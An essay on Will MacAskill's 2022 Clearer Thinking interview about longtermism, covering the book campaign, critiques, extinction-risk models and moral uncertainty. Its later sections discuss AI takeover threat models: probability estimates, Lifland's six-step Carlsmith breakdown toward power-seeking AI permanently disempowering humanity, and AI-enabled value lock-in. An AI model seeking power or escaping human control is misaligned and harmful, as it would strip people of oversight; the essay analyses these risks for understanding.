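# Will MacAskill on the Clearer Thinking podcast (September 2022): longtermism and What We Owe the Future

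## The episode and the publicity campaign for the book

In episode 121 of the Clearer Thinking podcast, *Estimating the long-term impact of our actions today* (2022), Spencer Greenberg interviews the philosopher William MacAskill about longtermism, the subject of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. The 66-minute episode is dated 7 September 2022 in the podcast's feed and 8 September on its website. By then the book had been on sale for three weeks in the United States and about one week in Britain.

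MacAskill was an associate professor of philosophy at Oxford and a co-founder of three charities: Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a tenth of their income, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. According to the show's biographical note, the three have moved over $200 million to effective charities. Greenberg, who hosts the show, trained as a mathematician and has founded several small companies. Josh Castle produces the show. The two men already knew each other, and MacAskill says Greenberg may have taught him a rule of thumb for choosing between gambles "many years ago". Greenberg is friendly to MacAskill's cause but tells him that he considers himself neither a longtermist nor a "shortermist".

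### The terms and the book

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and act on what they find. Longtermism developed within it. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, in another interview the same summer, that longtermism is the view that influencing the long-term future for the better is a key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism makes it the top priority. A government acting on the weaker view could add pandemic defence to a budget that still pays for schools and pensions, while one acting on the strong view would have to judge even schools and pensions mainly by what they do for the far future.

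Much of the interview depends on the idea of expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A project with a one-in-ten chance of saving 50 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of five lives. By that measure it ranks above a project certain to save four, even though it has a nine-in-ten chance of saving nobody.

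*What We Owe the Future* has ten chapters in five parts. In Part I, MacAskill makes the case for longtermism and argues that people alive now can shape the course of history. Part II is about changes in the values that guide civilisation, including value lock-in, in which one set of values comes to govern the world and can no longer be changed. Part III covers extinction, the collapse of civilisation and technological stagnation. In Part IV, he asks whether it is good to create happy people and whether the future is likely to be good. Part V is a single chapter on what to do.

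MacAskill wrote the book for general readers, which shaped what he left out. Soon after publication he told effective altruists that he had written chapters 2 to 7 for someone who thinks it's crazy that we can improve the distant future. He had not tried to rank the ways of doing so. A book for people already in the movement would have had more numbers and rough calculations, more about artificial intelligence, and much more about priorities. Greenberg spends a good part of the hour on this missing material, particularly on how far anyone should trust such calculations.

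### The campaign

The campaign began about five months before publication, in March 2022, when MacAskill asked effective altruists to preorder the book. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Book Review*, recalls doing so, then being briefly puzzled when a copy arrived on his doorstep.

Advance orders mattered to MacAskill because they count as first-week sales for the New York Times bestseller list, so months of orders can count toward a single week. Booksellers also use them to forecast demand. If Amazon and Barnes & Noble took this for just another philosophy book, they would buy few copies, not promote it and perhaps run out. Booksellers had run out of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, after Elon Musk tweeted about it. The publisher also needed persuading, because it had planned the small print run usual for a philosophy book, and a reprint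 could take more than a month.

MacAskill cited a 2004 study that found a place on the bestseller list raised sales by 57% for first-time authors but by only 13 or 14% for the average book over its first year. He had published before, so the lower figure is probably the better guide. He also wanted to use the list to get journalists and other influential people talking about longtermism. He hoped the book might do for future generations what Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* did for animals. The people he wanted the idea to reach included philanthropists, political decision-makers and those choosing a career.

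Abie Rohrig joined the team after the book was written and ran its publicity. The American edition came out on 16 August 2022 and the British one on 1 September. Time ran a cover story on the movement, with a profile of MacAskill by Naina Bajekal. Gideon Lewis-Kraus spent several days with him for a New Yorker profile of about 10,000 words. MacAskill wrote essays based on the book for the New York Times, the BBC, Foreign Affairs and The Atlantic, and talked to Ezra Klein, Sam Harris, Tim Ferriss and Tyler Cowen on their podcasts. Several YouTube animation channels, including Kurzgesagt, released films on the book's themes. Alexander wrote that MacAskill is "the greatest English writer since Shakespeare" if the point of a book is, as an academic once told him, to provide an excuse for a public relations campaign.

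The book reached number 7 on the New York Times hardcover nonfiction list, marked with a dagger, which means that some shops had reported bulk orders. The team explained that MacAskill was speaking at a couple of events whose organisers bought copies for everyone attending, and that university groups had ordered sets for their autumn reading groups, early enough to increase the print run. The team said these purchases were a minority of sales but gave no figure, so it is hard to know whether the book would have made the list without them. The explanation is plausible, and groups that order books to read are not rigging the list. But the bulk orders make the ranking weaker evidence of interest from the general public.

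Greenberg's interview came out in the fourth week after the book's American publication. Like other book interviews, it opens with the host recommending the book. Greenberg then promises to go into the "nuts and bolts" for listeners who already know the idea, which few other hosts on the campaign could assume their listeners did. It is unclear whether the interview was formally part of the campaign. One reader who kept a list of the coverage had counted 21 podcasts, 32 articles and 8 other items by 23 September 2022, and this episode is not on it. The list does include Mark Goldberg, who hosts a different podcast, and a "Spencer Goldberg" who commented on an NPR programme and may well be Greenberg. Neither the transcript nor the show's notes record who proposed the interview. No source shows that Rohrig's team arranged it, and Greenberg and MacAskill, who had known each other for years, could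 easily have arranged it themselves.

The cost of the campaign is disputed. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian who is a persistent critic of longtermism, put the promotional budget at roughly $10 million in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article published on 22 November 2022 (Torres (2022), *What "longtermism" gets wrong about climate change*). Torres gave the basis for the figure the next month in Truthdig's *The Grift Brothers*. An unnamed person "with direct knowledge of the matter" had told Torres that MacAskill's team "floated" a ceiling of $10 million, thanks partly to support from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and that one of several PR firms received $12,000 a month.

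The $10 million figure was a ceiling that somebody floated, not a budget or a record of spending. The only payment in the story comes to $144,000 over a full year, about a seventieth of that. Some effective altruists flatly disbelieved the claim, and those who looked for a second source found only Torres. Others thought it would be reasonable anyway to spend heavily on a book one believes is important. The campaign clearly had professional help and money behind it, but the evidence does not establish that it cost $10 million.

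### The dispute over the message

Torres had raised a more interesting objection in Salon two days after the episode appeared on the show's website. *Selling "longtermism"* (Torres, 2022) argued that the public was getting a moderate longtermism designed for mass consumption, while the movement's leaders believed something much more radical.

The main evidence is a post that MacAskill wrote in 2019 about how to define "longtermism". He considered a weak definition, under which we should be particularly concerned that the long run goes well, and a strong one, under which this should be our greatest concern. He had at first proposed the strong definition and thought the view it described "probably right". He chose the weak one because it appealed to much of the wider public, including policymakers and business leaders, and because the movement would achieve most of its aims if people came to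 see the long-run future as one important priority. Torres concludes that MacAskill chose the definition essentially for marketing reasons.

Torres also points out that the book has almost nothing about digital people, conscious beings living in computer simulations. In a 2021 paper, MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves had allowed for some 10^45 of them in the Milky Way alone. When a reader on Reddit asked why the book left them out, MacAskill answered that he had wanted to discuss digital minds but had run out of space. Torres suspects that he feared they would sound too strange.

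The interview is good evidence against any charge that MacAskill hid his real view. Greenberg begins by describing longtermism as giving priority to the long-term future over the present. MacAskill separates the weak form from the strong one and explains that the book defends the weak form. Then, still in the first few minutes, he volunteers his opinion of the strong form: "I think it's more likely than not that that's true." When Greenberg asks for the case, MacAskill gives it at some length, including the possible size of the future and the things that might prove him wrong.

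The narrower charge is that MacAskill led with the weak form of longtermism partly because it persuades more people. Given the 2019 post, that seems to me clearly true.

He gives Greenberg a version of the same reasoning, saying that society spends almost nothing on the coming centuries, so even the weak claim is "more than enough" to radically change what it does. The argument is convenient, but it is also respectable, since people can agree on the next step without agreeing on the ultimate ranking of priorities. Greenberg observes that the strong claim "loses a lot more people".

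The interview can only partly clear MacAskill. Digital people never come up in it, so it has no bearing on that part of the complaint. His frankness with Greenberg, whose listeners enjoy this sort of argument, is also only weak evidence about what a reader of Time or a viewer of The Daily Show took away. MacAskill himself admitted to a tension in deciding what to say. When a reader asked, around the time of the launch, whether he spoke for the movement or as an independent scholar, he replied that he didn't see himself as representing anyone else, but that others did see him as a representative. He therefore weighed both considerations case by case and asked for advice.

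Some effective altruists, by contrast, thought MacAskill should drop the philosophy of future generations and just warn people that a catastrophe might kill them within decades. He thought this was a good argument but saw no conflict between the two messages. At the end of the interview, he and Greenberg agreed that even people who cared nothing for their grandchildren should put far more effort into addressing the risks.

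### How far the message reached

Just before the book's launch, in April 2022, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to the movement, surveyed 6,130 US adults for *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* and weighted the answers to match the population. Because people tend to claim knowledge they lack, the researchers asked everyone who ticked "effective altruism" on a list of terms to explain it, then graded the explanations by hand. They found that 6.7% of adults had heard of it by a lenient standard and 2.6% by a strict one. They did no such check for names, where 2.1% claimed to have heard of MacAskill and 11.2% of Peter Singer. The researchers remarked that it would be interesting to see whether new books or press coverage changed these numbers.

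Three years later, few Americans seemed to have heard of longtermism or MacAskill. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025. Only 5% claimed to have heard of "longtermism", fewer than the 8% who claimed to know "globally neutral advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. Between 1 and 2% claimed to have heard of MacAskill, about the same as for an invented name.

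These results don't establish a decline. The 2022 report gives no figure for "longtermism" to compare with. Awareness of effective altruism was only 1 to 2% on the lenient standard in 2025, but stricter grading may account for much of the drop. By then the researchers had begun to discard definitions that respondents had copied from the internet, a practice they had already suspected in 2022. The surveys do show that the campaign did not make longtermism or MacAskill widely known to Americans in any lasting way.

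They cannot detect much less than that. The United States has about 260 million adults, so if 200,000 of them had read the book, a sample of 5,600 would contain about four readers. That is far too few to stand out when 1 to 2% of respondents claim to recognise a person who does not exist.

The problem is worse for the people the campaign particularly hoped to reach. If 10,000 Americans count as influential policymakers or large donors, the expected number of them in the sample is 0.2, so the campaign could have won over every one without affecting the result. People choosing careers are more numerous, but a question about which words they have heard cannot show whether the campaign changed their choices. Finding out would require asking donors, officials and new recruits what had influenced them.

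In the 2025 survey, 20% claimed to know the name of Sam Bankman-Fried, at least ten times the share who claimed to know MacAskill's. Bankman-Fried was a major donor to effective altruism, and MacAskill had been an unpaid adviser to his Future Fund. Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022 amid a fraud for which he later went to prison. Greenberg covered the collapse without MacAskill in Clearer Thinking's *The FTX catastrophe* (2022). He interviewed MacAskill about it in Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (16 April 2024), after a law firm had finished the investigation that had kept MacAskill from speaking publicly.

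## How much weight to give the long-term future

MacAskill bases his case on three premises: that future people matter morally, that there could be enormous numbers of them, and that people alive today can affect how their lives go.

MacAskill argues that a later date doesn't by itself make someone's interests count for less. To support the first premise, he gave 80,000 Hours the example of a hiker who drops some glass on a trail, knowing that someone will cut themselves on it in 100 years' time. The delay doesn't excuse leaving it there. He doesn't claim that we owe future strangers everything we owe the people around us, and told Clearer Thinking that we have special relationships with people in the present and may have to repay what they have done for us.

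The second premise is mostly arithmetic. If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, it has about 700,000 years left. The Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and a civilisation that spread to other stars could last for trillions. MacAskill says that even on some of the most conservative estimates, future people outnumber us by 1,000 to one. That ratio is cautious even if humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammal species. With a steady population and 80-year lives, 700,000 years would bring nearly 9,000 people for each person now alive.

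MacAskill sees two ways to affect future people. We can make the future longer, by reducing the risk of extinction or of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or we can make it better, by influencing the values that guide it.

Michael Plant, a philosopher at Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre, doubts that the conclusion follows. In *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, Plant (2023) points out that philosophers matter too, that there could be many of them, and that we could make their lives better, but nobody would infer that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. He is right about the logic, but MacAskill can easily fill the gap by adding that future people are far more numerous than any such group and that society does almost nothing for them.

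Plant's other main objection is harder to answer. Most people of the far future are hypothetical, and if humanity goes extinct they will never exist to miss out on anything. Many philosophers think it is good to make people happy but morally neutral to create happy people. On that view, extinction would be terrible for the eight billion people who died, but the absence of trillions of future people would not make it worse. MacAskill replies that it would clearly be wrong to create someone whose whole life was torture, so it should be good to create someone whose life is wonderful. This argument is reasonable, but many philosophers reject the symmetry between the two cases.

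MacAskill tells Greenberg that the case for longtermism doesn't need to assume a particular view of population ethics, the branch of philosophy that deals with how to value possible future lives. That is fair for the weak form of longtermism, since preventing a catastrophe also saves people who already exist. But anyone who ranks extinction above every other problem because of the trillions of future lives that would be lost does need to assume that those lives count.

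### What the strong form adds

Strong longtermism depends on how helping the far future compares with everything else we could do. Greaves and MacAskill defined it precisely in their 2021 paper as the claim that, in the most important decisions we face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future.

Suppose future people outnumber us by 1,000 to one. Then a 0.1% chance of helping all of them has the same expected value as certainly helping everyone alive today by the same amount per person. If the chance is only 0.01%, helping people alive today has ten times the expected value. The strong form of longtermism therefore requires both a very large future and enough influence over it, while the weak form requires only enough of both to justify doing more than we do now.

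MacAskill defended only the weak form in public, partly because it has wider appeal and because society spends so little on future generations (perhaps 0.1% of its resources, by the guess he gave 80,000 Hours). Another reason was that he was very confident of the weak form and much less confident of the strong one. This fits what he told Greenberg, since a claim can be more likely than not and still have a good chance of being false.

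Greenberg asks where the uncertainty comes from, and MacAskill gives three ways he could be wrong. It may be that nothing we do can predictably change the very long-term future. Some yearly risk of extinction may never go away, which would make the future short. Or ethics may not be about promoting an impartial good at all.

If our influence on the far future is unpredictable, the third premise fails, and even the weak form is hard to defend. Plant makes this objection using the book's main historical example, the abolition of slavery. Even if the early abolitionists brought slavery's end forward by 300 years, which he considers generous, that falls far short of changing the world a million years from now.

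### A risk that never goes away

MacAskill gives the example of a 0.1% chance of extinction every year. If the yearly risk is a constant r, civilisation can expect to last 1/r years, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. At 0.1%, that is 1,000 years, somewhat less than the "thousands" he mentions to Greenberg. Humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving the next 1,000 years and about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000. To expect a million years, the yearly risk would have to fall to one in a million.

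If humanity has 1,000 years left, about a dozen people will be born for each person alive today, instead of 1,000 or more. That is still enough to support the weak form of longtermism, but it is a serious problem for the strong form.

The 0.1% figure isn't outlandish. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports the results of a forecasting tournament in which subject experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction, put it at 1%. Spread over about 80 years, these come to roughly 0.08% and 0.013% a year. If the annual risk never changed, humanity could expect to last about 1,300 more years on the experts' estimate and 8,000 on the superforecasters'.

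A constant risk also works like a discount rate. At 0.1% a year, a benefit 1,000 years from now is worth 37% of the same benefit today, because that is the chance anyone will be around to enjoy it. This is consistent with the hiker example, since the benefit counts for less only because it may never happen. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) applies the idea in an economic model. People who acknowledge that everything may end soon have reason to consume early, which can weaken their incentive to prevent the risk.

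The philosopher David Thorstad had worked out a formal version of the problem six months before the episode, in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), which extended a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. He was challenging the popular view that the risk of existential catastrophe is high and that reducing it is therefore astronomically valuable. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad argues that the first belief undermines the second.

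In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value v and carries the same risk r, now measured per century. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. The future is worth four centuries of human life if the risk is 20%, and 999 if it is 0.1%.

If someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone, the chance that they save the world is f times r. Saving it is worth v/r, counting the rest of this century's value and the uncertain centuries after it. The product is fv, because r cancels. Cutting the risk from 20% to 10% and cutting it from 2% to 1% are therefore both worth half a century of human life. In the more dangerous world you are more likely to make the difference, but you save a future that will probably end soon anyway. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one century.

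A century of life for today's eight billion people is 800 billion years, so reducing this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 80 billion years of life. That could still justify a large budget. But a donation that reduces the risk by one trillionth achieves only a trillionth of the century's value, and *High risk, low reward* suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may be better.

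Thorstad tries several ways to restore the astronomical value. Assuming that each century is better than the last helps, but mostly when the risk is low. If the value of a century grows with the square of time, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the present century when the risk is 20%, and almost 50,000 times when it is 0.2%. In the basic model, reducing the risk in all future centuries by a tenth, starting from 20%, is worth only five-ninths of a century.

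The defence that works best is the hypothesis that Thorstad, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, calls the time of perils. On this view, the risk is high now because we have acquired dangerous technologies, but if we survive the next few centuries, it will drop to a very low level and stay there. The table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of reducing this century's risk by a tenth, starting from 20%, if the hypothesis is true.

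| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The bottom row corresponds to the yearly risk of one in a million that a million-year future requires. Thorstad compares a short time of perils to a weekend on which you have a 20% chance of dying each day, followed by a long and happy life if you survive. It makes sense to spend a lot on getting through the weekend. But if this daily risk lasts all year, you will almost certainly die whatever you do, so you may as well enjoy the time you have.

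MacAskill gives Greenberg a version of the time-of-perils reply. He finds it "pretty plausible" that a mature civilisation with advanced technology would deliberately reduce the risk to a very low level, though he concedes that this might be impossible for some structural reason he hasn't thought of.

Thorstad thinks this sort of appeal to growing wisdom lacks detail. Greater unity between nations, for example, would make governments care about more of the people at risk, but several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting them would make the problem at most 20 times more important to each. He is also unconvinced that richer societies will buy ever more safety. The economic model behind this idea assumes that societies allocate their resources optimally and that danger comes from consumption, whereas the people most worried about extinction blame technology.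 Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids, but much less from a hostile AI or an engineered disease, which could also travel to Mars.

These are good reasons not to be confident that the danger will pass, but they don't show that it is unlikely to, and the strong form of longtermism doesn't require much confidence. Suppose you give the most favourable case in the table only a 10% chance, and otherwise expect the risk to stay at 20%. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is still worth about 16 centuries. If you give that case a 0.1% chance, the reduction is worth about a quarter of a century. The disagreement is therefore about which probability between 0.1% and 10% is reasonable, and neither MacAskill nor Thorstad settles it. Thorstad also sets aside, for lack of space, the argument that advanced AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of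 a single entity able to manage the risks. This omission matters a lot for MacAskill's view, because he thinks AI might let a regime last indefinitely.

### Doubts about ethics itself

MacAskill's remaining doubt about strong longtermism is that the case for it has a "consequentialist kind of flavor". Consequentialism is the view that only an action's consequences determine whether it is right. He thinks any sensible moral view cares about consequences to some extent. But ethics might mainly be about acting virtuously, respecting constraints and being just to the people with whom we have special relationships. If the idea of an impartial good that we should increase makes no sense, he says, much of the motivation for strong longtermism could disappear.

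This is a case of moral uncertainty, in which one can know all the facts and still be unsure which moral view is correct. MacAskill wrote his doctoral thesis on how to handle it, and then a book with two colleagues, *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020). He never presents the formal theory to Greenberg, but its basic approach is to treat moral views as we treat uncertain facts. You ask how good an option is according to each view, multiply that value by your credence in the view (how likely you think it is to be true), and add up the results.

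Suppose a donor has 20% credence in an impartial view and 80% credence in a view based on duties to people alive today. On the impartial view, a gift to prevent extinction scores 100 and a gift to a hospital scores 10. On the other view, the extinction gift scores 0 and the hospital gift scores 20. Weighted by credence, the extinction gift scores 20 (20% of 100) and the hospital gift scores 18 (20% of 10 plus 80% of 20). The donor should therefore give to prevent extinction, despite having 80% credence in a view on which that gift does no good.

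The result depends on the scale we choose for each view's scores. If we double every number on the duties view, it still ranks the options in the same order, by the same relative margins, but the hospital now scores 34 and wins. Neither view specifies how many of its units equal one of the other's. In *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, an interview about his thesis, MacAskill applies this rule only when the theories measure how much better one option is than another and we can compare those amounts across theories. Some moral views only rank options. In *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2019) warned that people had drawn practical lessons from moral uncertainty too simplistically.

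The comparison problem matters a great deal for longtermism. If the stakes are comparable, doubting the impartial view does little to weaken strong longtermism, because a 50% credence in that view turns 160 centuries into 80, which still far outweighs most alternatives. But if someone believes that duties to living people are on another scale, there may be no answer to how many future centuries would outweigh them.

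Utilitarianism, on which the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing, seems to be the view that supports MacAskill's conclusions most directly. But in his second interview with Greenberg, in April 2024, MacAskill said that he had once tried to work through his credences and had ended up at "like 3%" in utilitarianism. Some effective altruists have repeated this figure.

He said a large share of the rest went to error theory, on which no moral claim is true, and a very large share to some moral view that nobody has thought of yet. Among the known views on which something does matter, he was about 50–50 between consequentialism and its rivals. So the 3% is a misleading measure of how much weight he gives to consequences.

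His other statements are broadly consistent with this. In 2018 he put the chance that nothing matters at about half, but he ignores that possibility when deciding what to do, because if nothing matters, no choice can be a mistake (Future of Life Institute, *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, 2018). He also called classical utilitarianism the view he would defend in a seminar room in that interview. Two months before the Greenberg episode, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that he is not a utilitarian and prefers a compromise between several moral views (Conversations with Tyler, *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*, 2022). More recently, he told Peter Singer that he would choose something like classical utilitarianism if he had to pick, but that his credence in it is "very low" (Singer, *New podcast release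 Will MacAskill*).

### Visible wins and invisible effects

Later, Greenberg raises a more practical objection. You can see that the children you feed have eaten, and you can measure how many people still get malaria after you give out bed nets. Longtermists don't get such visible results, and he finds the work that only a longtermist would do "very wishy washy a lot of times". The more concrete projects, such as preparing for pandemics, are good on almost any view.

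MacAskill replies that if most value lies in the future, malaria work doesn't provide the feedback that matters either. The people it saves go on to build infrastructure, pay taxes, eat meat and add to climate change, and their countries' economies grow a little relative to others. We learn whether bed nets prevented malaria, but we never learn whether these effects made the next thousand years better. Similarly, someone testing whether a special light can sterilise a room can see whether it works and improve it, but can't see what it does for the distant future.

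This answers the complaint about feedback, but only for someone who already accepts that the long-term effects are what count. Greenberg points out that the reply also assumes that most of the effects of a short-term action are in the far future. Leaving five minutes late for the dentist may change the course of history, he says, because it changes who meets whom. But we have no idea whether the change will be good or bad, so on average we can ignore it. If the same is true of malaria work, we are left with the short-term benefit, which we know about.

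Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, supports him on the dentist. Her example is helping an old lady across the road. The delay this causes changes other people's journeys and eventually which children they conceive, and those children's lives matter far more than one safe crossing. These effects don't actually cancel out, but they do in expectation. Similarly, if you win or lose a pound on each of 10,000 coin tosses, you will typically end up about £80 from where you started, but your expected winnings are zero. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, and she thinks we can safely ignore it when choosing what to do. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) disputes this, arguing that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem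 is worse than she believes.

Greaves's example of complex cluelessness is bed nets from the Against Malaria Foundation, the same charity Greenberg mentions. In cases of complex cluelessness, we have real reasons to expect large effects in one direction, real reasons to expect them in the other, and no clear way to weigh them. Saving children probably affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. Unlike the stories about the dictator, these arguments are not mirror images of each other, so we can't assume that they balance.

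Greenberg's cancelling argument therefore works for the dentist but fails for the bed nets. He allowed for something like this when he said the argument holds unless there is some reason to think that helping people now tends to do harm later. There are reasons to think it does, and also reasons to think it tends to do good. Greaves suggests that in these cases we might not have a single probability, only a range that the evidence permits. If giving bed nets is better than not giving them at one end of the range and worse at the other, then under one of the rules she considers, both choices are permissible.

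MacAskill's defence differs slightly from Greaves's. He says that the later effects of malaria work are not merely chaotic, since they "would be predictable, if only we knew more". That isn't enough, because a decision should depend on what we have reason to expect now. If we had no evidence at all about those effects, they would drop out of the calculation, even if someone who knew more could predict them. He partly concedes this, explaining that he means what will actually happen, not what we can predict. He needs Greaves's argument, because in her cases we do have evidence and it points both ways.

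MacAskill grants that including the future may leave us clueless about much longtermist work as well as near-term work, but he thinks that work aimed at the long term does better. Greenberg then suggests that the long term might matter even though we can't work out our effects on it. MacAskill treats this as a separate criticism and answers it with the example of extinction. He says that if he stopped a terrorist from releasing a doomsday virus, he would definitely have raised the chance that humanity exists in a billion years, because extinction is permanent, while most changes get lost among countless later ones. He also mentions value lock-in, but says that the argument there takes more steps.

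This is a strong example, and it answers the claim that nobody can predictably affect the far future. But it assumes that the plot is real and that he stops it. The effects of actual attempts to reduce risk can be much less clear. Thorstad notes that even leading pessimists about extinction oppose research into deflecting asteroids, because people could use the technology to send one towards the Earth. The benefit of preventing extinction also lasts only for "however long humanity would have lived otherwise", in MacAskill's words. If the yearly risk of extinction stays at 0.1%, stopping the virus gives humanity an expected thousand more years, and the chance that anyone is alive in a billion years is practically zero.

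## Which risks MacAskill named and how likely he thought them

The doomsday virus is a hypothetical case, and how much it matters depends on the chance of something like it happening. MacAskill had already put numbers on several such dangers earlier in the interview. On Clearer Thinking, Greenberg had raised the worry that longtermism relies on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. MacAskill replied that the risks he had in mind were "really quite significant", and gave these estimates:

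| Event | MacAskill's estimate | Time span he stated |
|---|---|---|
| A third world war | 20%, "maybe one in three" | His lifetime |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) that greatly speeds up technological progress | One in three or more | None |
| An existential catastrophe resulting from AGI | About 10% | None |
| A pandemic that ends civilisation | About 0.5% | None |

AGI means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. MacAskill added that he worried more about people misusing AI than about AI takeover, in which the systems seize control.

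If his lifetime means roughly another 50 years, the war estimate comes to between 0.4% and 0.8% a year. Humanity could survive a world war and recover, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the last two. The pandemic figure of 0.5% is small beside the others, but it is five times the one in 1,000 risk of death that MacAskill says would stop anyone from boarding a plane.

### What the 10% means

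The transcript runs the two AGI figures together in a badly punctuated passage, and the 10% can be read in two ways. It could be the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives, which would make the total risk a third of 10%, or about 3%. Or it could be the total risk, which would make the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives about 30%.

MacAskill had published estimates a few weeks earlier in What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*. He put the chance of misaligned AI taking control of civilisation this century at around 3%. He also gave a 30% chance that economic growth would become much faster than it is now, perhaps because of AI. These figures fit the first reading well, since 10% of 30% is 3%.

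But the written figures don't show which reading is right, because the 3% covers only takeover, while the figure he gave Greenberg covers any existential catastrophe resulting from AGI. If human misuse is at least as likely as takeover to cause such a catastrophe, the total should be 6% or more, which fits the second reading better. He wrote in the same note that he was much more concerned about bad human values becoming permanent than about misaligned AI.

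They do put his other spoken estimates in context. Leaving out AI takeover, he put the chance of civilisation ending this century at between 0.1% and 1%, mostly because of engineered diseases, automated weapons and technologies nobody has thought of yet. He gave a 10% chance to a catastrophe that kills billions, and a 35% chance to economic growth slowing towards stagnation, which he considered the most likely course for the century. He thought most of the risk comes from scenarios in which the great powers are fighting a hot or cold war, which helps explain why he named war first when he answered Greenberg.

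MacAskill is therefore more optimistic about survival than his colleague Toby Ord, who puts the total existential risk this century at about one in six. MacAskill warned that his own numbers were extraordinarily uncertain and that he would probably disagree with several of them by the time the book came out.

His estimate for AGI was low even among his associates. Later in September 2022, the Future Fund, which he advised, announced prizes for work that changed its views on AI. MacAskill co-wrote the announcement, but the probabilities in it came from his colleague Nick Beckstead, who gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2043 and 60% by 2100. The estimates differ partly because MacAskill was talking about a narrower event, AGI that causes a very rapid increase in the rate of technological progress. Beckstead counted AI that could do any person's job for $25 an hour or less, or that transformed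 the world as profoundly.

Beckstead also thought that if AGI arrived by 2070, there was a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of it and go extinct or lose much of its potential. The fund offered $500,000 to anyone whose analysis moved that figure to 7% or 35%. FTX filed for bankruptcy before the contest closed, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

### Optimism about alignment, and Lifland's criticism

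In August 2022, a reader asked MacAskill why he seemed relatively optimistic about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. He said that AI itself, including language models, would help a lot with safety research. He also said that societies tend to be very cautious about new technologies and that governments are happy to slow them down. He doubted that AGI was very near or that AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it almost overnight, so he expected society to react strongly as AGI approached. Finally, nobody had convinced him that alignment was extremely hard.

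Most of these reasons assume there is enough time. Cautious governments can't do much about a danger that arrives before they understand it, and safety researchers can't make much use of AI assistance if the dangerous systems come only weeks after the helpful ones. MacAskill recognised this and said much of the risk lay in the fast scenarios he thought unlikely.

Eli Lifland, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, thought the book badly understated the danger. He put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover this century at 35%, more than ten times MacAskill's figure. He reached it by following a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which divides the path to catastrophe into six steps, each conditional on the ones before:

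| Step | Lifland's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan and outperform people at gaining power | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 85% |
| Systems that don't seek power are much harder to build than ones that do but look attractive to use | 75% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 90% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 80% |
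| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 35%. (Lifland first published 44%, until a reader checked the multiplication.)

Small disagreements about each step compound quickly because the probabilities are multiplied. Lifland's six probabilities average about 84%. If they averaged 56%, the product would be 3%, so someone who found every step slightly more likely than not could reach MacAskill's number. A reader found it suspicious that Lifland's answers to six very different questions all fell between 75% and 95%. Lifland replied that Carlsmith had built the list by breaking up a claim he already took seriously, so there was no reason to expect the answers to be spread evenly.

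Other forecasts were mostly closer to Lifland's. Carlsmith had raised his estimate of the risk by 2070 from 5% to over 10%, and Samotsvety's combined forecast for takeover by 2100 was 25%. These forecasters had read much of the same material and often discussed it with each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently. It still suggests that 3% was lower than most estimates by people who had studied the question closely.

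Lifland also complained that readers would misunderstand what longtermists consider most important, because MacAskill gave his own probabilities only in an endnote. This seems right, since a reader of the main chapters could easily miss how much he thought AI mattered. Around the time of the launch, MacAskill told effective altruists that he, like most people working on existential risk, believed the large majority of it came from AI. He also said the idea of AI risk did badly when researchers tested messages on the educated public. MacAskill praised Lifland's review as constructive but said he was too busy to answer it fully.

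### How values could become permanent

Lifland and MacAskill also disagreed about which AI danger deserved more attention. In the book, MacAskill first discusses how people could use AI to entrench their values, then turns to AI takeover. In the episode, he spends only a few sentences on value lock-in and leaves the details to the book. He tells Greenberg that with advanced AI, those in power could ensure that they or their ideology "persisted indefinitely".

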